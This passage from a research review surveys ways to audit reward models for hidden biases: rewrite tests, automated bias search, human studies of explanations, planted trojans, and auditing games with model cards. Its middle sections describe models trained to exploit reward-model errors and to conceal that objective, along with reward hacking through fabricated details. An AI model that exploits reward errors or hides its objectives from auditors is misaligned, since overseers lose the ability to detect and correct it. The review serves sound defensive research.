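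The correction assumes that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction, and that they change the score by the same amount with and without the attribute. The first assumption could easily fail for length. If a language model adds headings whenever it lengthens a reply and removes them whenever it shortens one, the headings differ between the two rewrites and their effect doesn't cancel. The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model gives extra points for headings in long replies but not in short ones.

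When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than in a plain comparison of replies with and without each attribute. They suggest that the well-known preference for long replies may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Longer replies tend to be better in other ways, so the effect of length in a plain comparison includes the effects of those other qualities. One reward model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it first appeared.

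However, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with a new bias towards the styles of particular language models. The two studies used different methods, so both can be right. Length bias may be smaller than people believed and still be large enough to matter.

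Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice. However, double rewriting produces an average, because the side effects of rewriting cancel only over many texts. An overseer who reads a single pair still has to look for unintended changes, and a slight shift in tone is much harder to see than corrected spelling.

### A language model that proposes the biases

Jiang and colleagues could test only the attributes on their list. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose the attributes instead. It reads several scored replies to the same prompt and suggests attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Other language models add each attribute to ordinary replies, and the reward model scores the edited versions. The program keeps the most promising attributes, asks for variations on them,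 and repeats the process.

A feature counted as a bias only if it raised the average score and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged that it made the reply worse. Any mistake that Claude shares with the reward model would therefore go unnoticed. Three language models from different companies did the final rewriting, because a side effect specific to one is unlikely to appear in the others. If all three share a habit, this safeguard is weaker than double rewriting.

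Wang and colleagues examined an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, on 20 topics ranging from Python debugging to dream interpretation. The program found 17 candidate biases in 7 of the topics, and 10 of those biases held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest candidate was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. None of the sampled replies had triple spacing, but one contained a typing error, which led the program to propose that the reward model favored spelling mistakes. Spelling mistakes lowered the score, and so did repeated words. The program then tried extra space between words, which raised the score by 0.91 on the prompts used at that stage, and this led it to triple spaces. Testing variations can therefore find features that are absent from the sampled replies. But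 Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may never pick up some of these biases in training.

A more worrying candidate concerns questions about events that never happened. The program proposed that the reward model gives higher scores to replies to these questions when they include a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. For example, a rewriter took a reply that declined to comment on a newspaper's correction and added a denial from an invented editor. After reading such results, the researchers suspected a broader problem, which they described as adding specific, false details about the made-up event. Such details raised the score by 2.5 on average, although the judge preferred the edited reply only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.5 implies about a 92% chance that people would prefer the reply with the fabricated details.

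The program's description was accurate but too narrow, and people were needed to spot the general pattern, so Wang and colleagues recommend reading the pairs. They also tested whether a reader could identify the edited feature from the pairs alone by showing random pairs to a language model, which gave essentially the right description in the vast majority of cases. This is encouraging, but the user was simulated, and someone who recognises what changed must still decide whether the change deserves a higher score.

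That decision can be difficult. One of the 17 candidates is a suggestion to speak to a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress. Wang and colleagues count it as undesirable, and it seems out of place in a reply about whether Tupac Shakur is hiding in Cuba, but some overseers would consider it kind.

To estimate how many biases the program misses, the researchers added some to a reward model. They gave a bonus to the scores of replies that open with a word like "Sure", contain section headings, or contain lists, and then added random noise. The program could often propose the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. However, the language model may have been guessing. Cheerful openings, headings and lists are among the most familiar features of chatbot replies, so it might propose them without much evidence from the scores.

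Success depended more on how common the feature was. The program did best when a fair share of the sampled replies had the feature and a fair share didn't, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. The experiment also covered only the initial proposals, not the later variations that led to triple spacing. Wang and colleagues conclude that they have probably not missed any obvious and pervasive biases, but that others likely remain.

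### The add-and-remove test

Checking each explanation by rewriting replies takes time, so He and colleagues trained a model, RewardExplainer, to write explanations that would pass the check. Given two replies and which one scored higher, it describes each possible reason in a sentence. They first trained it on explanations written by GPT-4o. They then had it write several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, tested them all against the reward model, and trained it to favour those that passed.

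An explanation passes in both directions if adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring reply raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring reply lowers that reply's score. The table shows the results for one reward model on 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair. It includes an adapted version of Jiang and colleagues' method, in which GPT-4o picks three of their 15 attributes for each pair.

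| Source of the explanation | Adding works | Removing works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer | 65% | 59% | 48% |

With two other reward models, the best versions of RewardExplainer passed in both directions 41% and 45% of the time, so an overseer should expect an explanation to fail the test more often than not, even if it sounds sensible. The test is also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts. In one case that counted as a full success, adding an invitation to specify which type of wave the user meant raised a poor reply's score by 2.5, but removing a similar invitation from a good reply lowered its score by only 0.3.

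The result is still better than chance. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the two outcomes were independent, an explanation would pass both tests 25% of the time. This baseline is rough, since the attributes of Jiang and colleagues passed less often than that. A failure also doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong. The rewriter may have edited clumsily, or the behaviour may help a weak reply without being essential to a strong one. It therefore makes sense to test each explanation and discard those that fail, which an overseer can do without knowing why they failed.

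He and colleagues also report up to 92% accuracy in predicting the reward model's preferences from RewardExplainer's explanations, compared with about 75% from GPT-4o's. In this test, a language model reads an explanation and the two replies it describes, then picks the reply that fits it better. This is much easier than predicting preferences in new cases, because RewardExplainer had access to which reply scored higher when it wrote the explanation. If it wrote "contains a bulleted list" and only the higher-scoring reply had one, the language model would pick correctly even if the list had no effect on the score. High accuracy shows that the explanations describe real differences between the replies, but the add-and-remove test is better evidence about causes. Neither test involved human participants.

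Some explanations that passed point to real problems. A user asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One reply gave 4 without working and scored 2.4. Another worked through the steps, arrived at 24, and scored 4.8. According to RewardExplainer, the model rewards step-by-step explanation. Adding steps to the short reply raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. Showing the steps is normally good, but here it earned a higher score for an answer further from the correct one.

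He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair reward models. They kept only explanations that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, and grouped them into flaws such as padding and overly polished language. They then added each flaw to replies that people had rejected and trained the model to keep scoring those replies lower. On a benchmark of reward hacking, one model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the explanations. For the strongest of the three models, the targeted data raised accuracy only 0.4 points more than ordinary data did.

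### Whether counterfactuals help people

Researchers have only occasionally tested counterfactual explanations of other AI systems on people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any user testing. The paper's own study had 127 participants and used a simulated app that assesses whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving.

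Participants saw a person's weight, sex, number of drinks, drinking time and whether they had eaten, and guessed the app's verdict. They then saw the correct answer with one of three texts. The counterfactual version said, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. The causal version said he was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and the control version repeated the verdict. Afterwards, participants predicted the app's verdicts on new people without help.

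People who had read counterfactuals predicted more accurately than the control group, but no more accurately than people who had read causal explanations. They still reported greater satisfaction and trust than the causal group. Warren and colleagues worry that a method people like better but don't learn more from can produce unwarranted trust in the system.

They also found that people understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more readily than explanations about quantities, such as weight. If this carries over to reward models, an overseer will learn more easily that a link lowers the score than that each extra sentence raises it slightly.

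Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, ran four further experiments, using the alcohol app and an unfamiliar task about the safety of chemicals. In the first, 177 people rated the explanations for 16 cases and then predicted the AI's decisions on 16 new ones. They again judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted no better with them. In the second, people made their own decisions instead of predicting the AI's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy. An explanation can therefore teach people about the subject without teaching them more about the system, which is what an overseer needs to learn about.

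In the last two experiments, where the AI's decisions and explanations were wrong, people did worse on the familiar task than on the unfamiliar one. The reverse happened when the AI was right. Their knowledge of alcohol presumably led them to expect sensible decisions. An overseer who examines a flawed reward model is in a similar position, because everyone has expectations about what makes a good reply.

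Explanations can also improve people's measured understanding without making them feel that they understand better. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions of an AI's decisions without reliably increasing their confidence or trust. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports something similar for game-playing agents. Participants who saw altered game screens scored 50% of the maximum on a test of what strategies the agents followed, compared with 37% in earlier work, but they were dissatisfied with the explanations, and some complained about visual artefacts. Their better understanding also didn't help them choose the right agent for a given task, partly because people made wrong assumptions about the game, such as that an agent that survives longer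 will score more points.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports the human experiment closest to inferring a reward. Participants saw what would have followed if an agent had chosen a different action, and had to identify the agent's preferences. They generally did better than guessing, but in one version, which chose the situations by how often they occurred, the counterfactuals alone sometimes gave no advantage over guessing. People did significantly better when they also saw the expected reward split into its components. Like the bar charts that Anderson and colleagues tested, this breakdown requires a reward with named parts, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have.

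In *ACTER* (2024), non-experts watched an agent crash and picked the earlier action that it should have changed. Those who had learned from counterfactuals chose correctly 42.6% of the time, compared with 42.2% for those whose explanations suggested no alternative action. The paper suggests that the chains of events were too long for people to follow. The pairs that Wehner and colleagues generated avoid this difficulty, since their best search produced paths averaging fewer than three steps. But paths that short cannot show a flaw that takes longer to appear, such as the repeated bonus that Rahtz and colleagues' agent learned to collect.

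## Tests with a planted objective

Nobody knows what an ordinary reward model really rewards, so nobody can mark an overseer's conclusion about it right or wrong. For example, an overseer who reads some top-scoring replies might conclude that the model gives higher scores to confident language, which may sound plausible but be mistaken. Experimenters can solve this problem by building a preference or flaw into a model and asking people who don't know about it to find it. They can then count how many people name the planted objective and compare groups that saw different evidence.

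Planting an objective can also test whether the relevant features can be discovered. Most of the robot experiments did not test this, because the researchers named those features in advance. Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, but they had a language model search for them. The experiments with people used other kinds of model.

### Triggers hidden in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 flaws in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each flaw, called a trojan, links a trigger to a wrong class. For example, when a fork appears in a picture, the network often labels the picture a cicada. Four triggers were small patches pasted onto the image, such as a smiley emoji. Four were styles that covered the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects.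 Planting the trojans lowered accuracy on normal photographs by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have given little sign of them.

The researchers then tried nine methods of generating images that might reveal the triggers. Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and participants saw the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. They then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, chosen to be similar in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people judged each method's images, and another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together.

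The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each type. Casper and colleagues tested two versions of feature visualization on internal units and two on the output for the wrong class. The table includes the better version from each pair. The other averaged 12% in both cases.

| What participants saw | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, a tool for reconstructing triggers | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
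| Feature visualization of internal units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Patches optimized pixel by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature visualization of the wrong class's output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Fragments of real images, chosen by a search | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Patches from a retrained image generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Patches from an adjusted image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
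| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Visualizing the wrong class's output is most like generating a high-reward example, because both maximize the model's final score. It worked better than visualizing internal units, which is evidence for the proposal over ordinary feature visualization. But the methods that used an image generator worked even better. They search for a small picture that makes the network output the wrong class when pasted onto other photographs.

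A likely reason is that the highest-scoring image for "cicada" mostly shows cicadas. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered a later competition on the same trojans, found that maximizing the class score tended to bring out the normal features of the class and hide the planted one. Similarly, the replies that a flawed reward model scores highest may have many good qualities that make the flaw hard to notice. An overseer could also search for the small addition that most raises the score of a mediocre reply, which would have fewer good qualities to obscure the flaw.

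The averages don't show how widely results varied between trojans. For the fork trojan, 98% of people answered correctly with patches from the adjusted generator, but 1% did with patches from the retrained one. That is far below guessing, so the retrained generator's images must have led people to a wrong answer. An overseer who used only that generator would have no way of knowing the images were misleading.

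Results above 12.5% can also be misleading. TABOR's images looked much like random noise, yet 45% of the people who saw them correctly chose jellybeans as the style for one trojan. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the others. The true baseline can therefore be well above chance, as with Colin and colleagues' uninformative photographs.

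The researchers also tested 16 tools that highlight the influential parts of an existing image. Even when the image contained a patch trigger, most of the tools struggled to mark it better than a simple edge detector did. Methods that search a collection of images may also miss a trigger that is in the collection. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the real images that one method searches, its top ten results included the right patch for only two of the four.

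### Naming a trigger without options

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to beat the 49%. Entrants supplied ten images or captions for each trojan, and the organizers again surveyed 100 people. Yun's team set a new record by retraining an image generator with an added term that kept its patches from resembling the wrong class. At least one method from the original study or the competition had now helped people find each patch and object, but the styles remained hard to find.

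The organizers had also planted four secret trojans, each triggered by an ordinary object, and entrants had to name the objects. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, two of the five entries had all four right, two had three, and one had only one. In the entry with one correct answer, the guess for the trojan that makes the network label an image as a drum was "barrel", but the trigger was a carrot. The guess for the punching bag trojan was "boxing gloves", but the trigger was a potted plant. A normal network would probably associate both wrong guesses with those classes, so the method may have revealed something true about the network other than the planted flaw.

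The two entries that found all four triggers used methods that compare the altered network with an ordinary one, which helps filter out such normal associations. An overseer could compare several reward models in a similar way, but would not have one known to be free of the flaw.

These results are encouraging, since the entrants named objects without a list to choose from. However, they were researchers using methods they knew well, and they knew there were four objects to find. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so finding them may be much easier than finding a natural flaw. The participants also never had to judge whether a feature was a flaw, because a fork in an image is obviously not evidence of a cicada.

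### A language model trained to exploit reward model errors

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, is more directly about reward models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate or penalizing advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that describe these errors as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

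The model began to exploit the other five as well, although nothing had rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited new errors when a news article in its prompt described them. Marks and colleagues conclude that it had learned the general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when questioned.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to known reward model errors and list more than 90% of them.

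| Team | Access | Route to the objective | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model internals and training data | An internal feature | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Model internals and training data | Odd behaviour, then internal features | 31 hours |
| 3 | Training data and the model, but no sparse autoencoders | Revealing replies, then a keyword search | 10 hours |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 hours |

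All three successful teams eventually found some of the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data they received. Once a team knew about the errors, it could get the full list by searching the data or asking the model.

One researcher on Team 1 made the team's discovery by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which sparse autoencoder features became active. One was a feature for reward model errors, which led to the documents. After the game, Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search for text similar in meaning to that sentence ranked one of the documents 20th, so the task may not have required looking inside the model.

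Team 2 started by noticing habits in the model's behaviour, such as ending an unrelated reply with a film recommendation, and found features that were active when the model abruptly changed topic. The team used related features to find more habits, then wrote a prompt listing the habits. The eighth most active feature on that prompt represented reward model errors.

Team 3 wrote the start of a reply, ending with "I should remember not to mention", and had the model continue it hundreds of times. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an invented Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found the documents by searching for a fictional person's name that happened to recur in them.

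Team 4 listed fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their common cause. Without the training data, its members could not rule out that someone had deliberately trained the model to have each odd habit. They sometimes came close to finding the cause, such as when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average.

Noticing evidence of the planted objective did not always help the other teams either. The model often added chemical elements' atomic numbers or countries' populations in brackets, because it had been trained on text saying that reward models score such additions highly. Some investigators wrongly suspected that these numbers contained coded messages and spent time searching for them.

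Some differences between the game and the proposal favour the proposal, and others count against it. An ordinary reward model learns from comparisons between replies, so its training data contain no document that describes its flaws. An overseer therefore could not use the method that all three successful teams used, and the team that relied on behaviour alone failed.

On the other hand, the overseer has an easier task. Team 4 had to explain why a trained model behaved as it did, with no scores to search or compare, while the overseer only needs to know what raises a score. If a real reward model overrated chocolate, a search for its highest-scoring lasagne recipe might well find one that contains chocolate. The overseer could then remove the chocolate and check whether the score fell. But a search through recipes would not reveal the model's preference for a certain style of variable name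 in Python code, another of the 52 errors, so the overseer would have to search many kinds of prompt.

Marks and colleagues caution that four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few to rank the techniques.

### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way and released the model and its data. Their version keeps the objective better hidden. After the original auditing game, Marks and colleagues found that their model sometimes revealed information about the errors when it wrote the user's side of a conversation (1.2% of attempts) or continued a text about the assistant (11.4%). Both rates were nearly zero in the replication.

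The researchers did find an internal feature that is active when the model exploits several errors, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending films. To someone who knows the objective, the feature looks like a common cause of these behaviors. But in the original Llama, it responds mostly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, so an investigator could easily have dismissed it. No human team audited this model, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped one.

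### Investigators that are AI models

Games with human teams are slow, and people can't play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The versions also differ in how the researchers planted the behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess. After each investigation, Claude submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any is right.

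With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue. The training method made a large difference. For models that learned the behaviour from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

One of the tools resembles showing an overseer a selection of extreme examples. A separate program, Petri, held conversations with each model from 106 starting instructions, and the investigator read the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations. With this tool, overall success fell slightly, to 30.9%. The investigator found that a model deferred to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with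 60 without Petri.

In runs where the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of these runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Examples can therefore help an investigator find the flaws they contain but distract it from other flaws. An investigator can also misinterpret a flaw that the examples contain. The summaries for one model described its enthusiasm growing over a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

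An AI investigator is a simulated user, so people might not make the same mistakes. Haiku is also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of the same tools. They also acknowledge that Llama has quirks of its own, so an investigator that reports one of those can be right about the model and still fail the test.

### The missing experiment

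None of these studies showed people examples generated from a reward model with a planted objective. Merker and colleagues' experiment with a faulty robot came close, but their participants knew all the possible objectives in advance.

To fill the gap, researchers could alter some of the human comparisons used to train a reward model so that it learns an unusual preference, such as one for replies that cite a precise but irrelevant number. They would train a twin on the unaltered comparisons. They would then edit ordinary replies to confirm that the preference raises scores in the altered model but not in the twin, and train a chatbot on the altered model to see whether it learns to exploit the preference. One group of participants would read high-reward, low-reward and borderline examples generated from the altered model. A second would read the highest- and lowest-scoring replies from a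 large existing collection, and a third would read random replies. These three groups would also see the altered model's scores. A fourth would read examples generated from the twin, to measure how often people name the planted preference by luck or report a flaw that isn't there. All the groups would have the same amount of time, and none would know whether their model had a flaw.

Participants would describe in their own words what the model rewards, and judges who don't know each participant's group would mark the answers. Participants would also predict which of two new replies scores higher, including pairs in which the planted preference favours the worse reply, and decide whether to approve the model for use in training. If 30% of people found the preference from real replies and 50% from generated ones, the researchers would need about 93 people in each group, about as many as in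 the trojan study, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

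## Model cards and other written descriptions

An overseer who doesn't want to run a search can read what the developer has written about the reward model. The usual format is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They suggested one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. They were reacting to commercial systems whose errors were discovered only after release, such as face recognition software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student.

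"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly calls on developers to break down test results by group and by combinations of groups. It cites a lawsuit against General Motors that Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost in 1976. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people couldn't have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for the factory were men.

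The same thing can happen with a reward model. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs of replies, of which 500 are about medicine, 500 are long, and 50 are both. The model picks the better reply in 20% of the long medical pairs and 90% of all the others. Its accuracy is then 83% on medicine, 83% on long replies and 86.5% overall, and a reader who saw only these figures would not know how poorly it does on long medical replies.

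### Documenting the objective

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) names the data, the model and the objective as the three basic elements of a machine learning task. Datasheets already documented the data and model cards documented the model, so the paper proposed Reward Reports to document the objective.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) sets out the Reward Report format, which has six sections and includes several questions that a model card doesn't. Designers list the metrics in the reward, the metrics they monitor but leave out of it, and why they leave them out. They describe known cases of reward hacking in the same field and how their system avoids them. They also name events that would make them revisit the report, and they keep a changelog of what they changed and why.

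Gilbert and colleagues argue that a series of model cards would not serve the same purpose. A system's effects change after release as people respond to it and developers retrain it. Model cards don't record what designers expected from a learning method or what evidence would show those expectations were wrong. The model behind an interface can also change while the interface stays the same. When they examined BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that collected feedback from its users, they asked questions such as which outputs would make Meta take it offline.

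Model cards and Reward Reports both apply to a reward model, because it is a model and also the objective for another system. For the sycophantic GPT-4o update, a model card could have correctly described the new thumbs-up signal as a good predictor of users' clicks. The problem came from adding that signal to the others, and a Reward Report covers how designers scaled the different parts of a reward against one another.

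### What developers publish about reward models

The cards for three leading open reward models leave out much of this. Skywork has one card for its Skywork-Reward-V2 family. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward* (2024) describes a 70-billion-parameter model, and NVIDIA (2025) describes a later model that scores replies against a principle the user writes, such as "correctness".

| | Skywork-Reward-V2 | NVIDIA, 2024 | NVIDIA, 2025 |
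|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 26 million pairs of replies | 37,120 rated replies | 77,564 replies with written feedback |
| What the model should prefer | Not specified | Helpful, correct and coherent replies | Whatever fits the user's principle |
| Accuracy | Seven benchmarks | No scores | Two benchmarks |
| Scored example | A sum about apples: 23.0 if right, 3.6 if wrong | None | "1+1": 4.9 if right, −4.9 if wrong |
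| Bias | No section | Measures against bias: "None" | Refers to a separate document |

The scored examples are meant to show programmers how to run the model. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Skywork's score gap of 19.4 implies that people would prefer the wrong sum about once in 270 million comparisons. An overseer learns nothing about the model's limits from such an easy case.

In its 2024 card, NVIDIA warns that the model may "produce output that is biased and toxic". The model outputs only numbers, so the warning was probably written with chatbots in mind. For an older reward model, NVIDIA warns more aptly of scores that are "biased or incorrect", but gives no example. The 2024 card also has "Not Applicable" in the entry for groups on which NVIDIA tested the model, although Mitchell and colleagues considered that breakdown the most important.

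A newer card is vaguer about values. In June 2026 NVIDIA released a generative reward model that it had used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to its technical report. If the user supplies no principle, the model applies "a general helpfulness principle". The version of the card on Friendli, a hosting service, does not define this principle (NVIDIA, 2026). It describes the test data as a mix of standard benchmarks but does not name them.

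Developers often know more than they put in the card. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that, in the early, human-checked stage of building the family's training data, a language model recorded each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators corrected these notes for the pairs they checked. The notes record the intended values in detail, and including a few of them in the card would have filled the gap.

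Liu and colleagues also looked for the model's weak spots. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on pairs that people had checked and retrieved similar pairs for further labelling. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct choice, the number retrieved was

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

A pair that the model got wrong brought in eight more pairs, one at p = 0.6 brought in four, and one at p = 0.9 brought in one. The pairs with p near 0.5 are borderline examples, in that their two responses have close scores. Skywork could have printed some of these in the model card without running a new search.

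### Facts that no example contains

A card can still give an overseer information that no set of scored replies would show. In the card for an earlier model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, Skywork reports removing 4,957 training pairs that overlapped heavily with the prompts in RewardBench. Without that note, a reader couldn't tell whether a high score on the benchmark came from judging replies well or from training on the benchmark's prompts.

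The same card describes how Skywork chose its safety data. Skywork trained a reward model on the other sources, scored the safety pairs with it, and kept only those where the response labelled as better got the higher score. Skywork found that this improved safety scores and largely preserved the other scores. The filter removes mislabelled pairs, but it also removes correctly labelled pairs that the model would have learned from. This gives an overseer a reason to search for high-reward examples among replies to dangerous requests.

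The V2 card also lists a version that Skywork calls experimental and recommends only for research, even though it has the best score on all seven benchmarks. This version was trained on the full 40 million pairs, with the preferred and rejected replies swapped in about a third of them.

### Rates and striking examples

The earlier Skywork model scored 93.1% on RewardBench, first among models of its size in October 2024. Liu and colleagues later tested it on RM-Bench, which varies the style of replies separately from their correctness. On the hard pairs, where the worse reply has the more elaborate style, the model picked the better reply 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. A reader of the 2024 card would have had no hint of this. Liu and colleagues also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve results on other benchmarks.

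This model was also one of the ten whose vocabularies Christian and colleagues searched. They found low scores for the names of ethnic, religious and sexual groups, and large differences between models with similar benchmark ranks. Neither finding appears in the models' cards. A card covers what the developer intended and chose to measure, while a search can turn up things nobody thought to measure. But Mitchell and colleagues had asked for results by group years earlier, so a developer who followed their proposal might have caught the low scores for group names without a search.

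A model card can report how often something happens. NVIDIA's 2025 card gives results for its 2024 model on RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts. The model was right on 92.2% of the easy pairs, where the better reply has the more elaborate style, and on 48.0% of the hard pairs, where the worse reply does. The margin of error on the second figure is about 3 percentage points, even counting each prompt only once. A generated example could show a polished wrong answer beating a plain correct one, but not that this happens about half the time. If an overseer saw it in five of ten randomly chosen pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Ten examples from a search for high scores would not support any estimate, because the search selects unusual examples.

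The newer NVIDIA model was right on 85.5% of the easy pairs and 80.5% of the hard ones. It did worse than its predecessor when style and correctness agreed, and far better when they conflicted. This is strong evidence that it relies less on style, and an overseer would have difficulty getting that evidence by reading clips or replies one at a time.

Benchmark scores also need careful reading. JudgeBench, the other test in NVIDIA's card, has only 350 pairs, so the 2.6-point gap between the two best models there amounts to nine pairs. Skywork's V2 card lists its earlier 8-billion-parameter model at 72.1 on RM-Bench, while the paper by Liu and colleagues lists the same model at 64.7. Benchmark scores are also averages, so a rare flaw barely changes them.

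### Whether written descriptions help readers

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. This suggests that cards influence which models people choose, but it doesn't show that cards help people understand what those models do.

Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence about written guidance, although their annotators judged replies rather than a reward model. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of reply pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, their labels raised the model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they also had written notes about the task and the user's wishes, and 74.2 under the full protocol, which added detailed rules, search engines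 and other language models. Scores for the three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points for unrelated reasons, so the benefit of the notes alone is uncertain, but the benefit of the full protocol is fairly clear. An overseer reading high-reward examples would probably also judge them better with a written guideline and a way to check facts.

A prediction test could compare cards and examples directly. In the experiment with a planted preference, another group could read only a card, written by someone who knows the training method and the benchmark scores but not the preference. These participants would have little chance of naming the preference, so the more useful measure would be how many of them approve the model. A table of high scores might make people overconfident.

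### A card entry that combines both

Examples and rates make up for each other's weaknesses, so a card could present them together. The entry below describes a reward model that overrates replies whose writer claims a professional qualification. Both the entry and its numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| High-reward example | A reply about a clicking knee that opens "As a surgeon of 30 years" scores 9.1. The best of 1,000 ordinary replies scores 7.4 |
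| Low-reward example | A reply that refuses to discuss knees scores −6.2 |
| Borderline example | An accurate reply without the claim scores 5.0, and a less accurate one with it scores 5.1 (borderline because the scores are close) |
| Search settings | 200 health questions fixed in advance, 10 starting replies for each, three strengths of the realism penalty |
| Share of search results | The claim appears in 1,240 of 2,000 results at the middle strength |
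| Effect on ordinary replies | Adding the claim raises the score of 810 out of 1,000 replies, by 0.9 on average |
| Frequency in ordinary data | 30 of 10,000 replies from the chatbot that will train on this model contain the claim |
| Not searched | Other subjects, other languages, longer conversations |

The three counts measure different things. The search ended in a claim of expertise 62% of the time, so the surgeon example was not just chance in a single run. The edits show that the claim itself raises the score, at least if the developer has checked for side effects of rewriting. The last count indicates how soon the pattern would appear in training. At a rate of 0.3%, a developer who samples 64 replies to each prompt would find at least one such claim for about one prompt in six, and reinforcement learning would then favour it. If none of the 10,000 replies had contained the claim,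 the developer could conclude only that the true rate was probably below 0.03%.

Developers have an interest in picking harmless examples to print. Fixing the questions before the search makes this harder, as does a rule for which results to print, such as the top result for each of the first five questions. Anyone can repeat the search on an open model using the settings in the entry, but for a closed model, readers would have to trust the developer or an outside auditor.

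The entry would fit under known failure modes in a Reward Report, where the developer can use the changelog to keep it current. The developer would repeat the search after retraining the reward model or changing its weight in the total reward, and would keep counting claims of expertise while the chatbot trains. If the share of replies containing such claims rose from 0.3% to 2%, the developer would have good reason to pause and read some of those replies.
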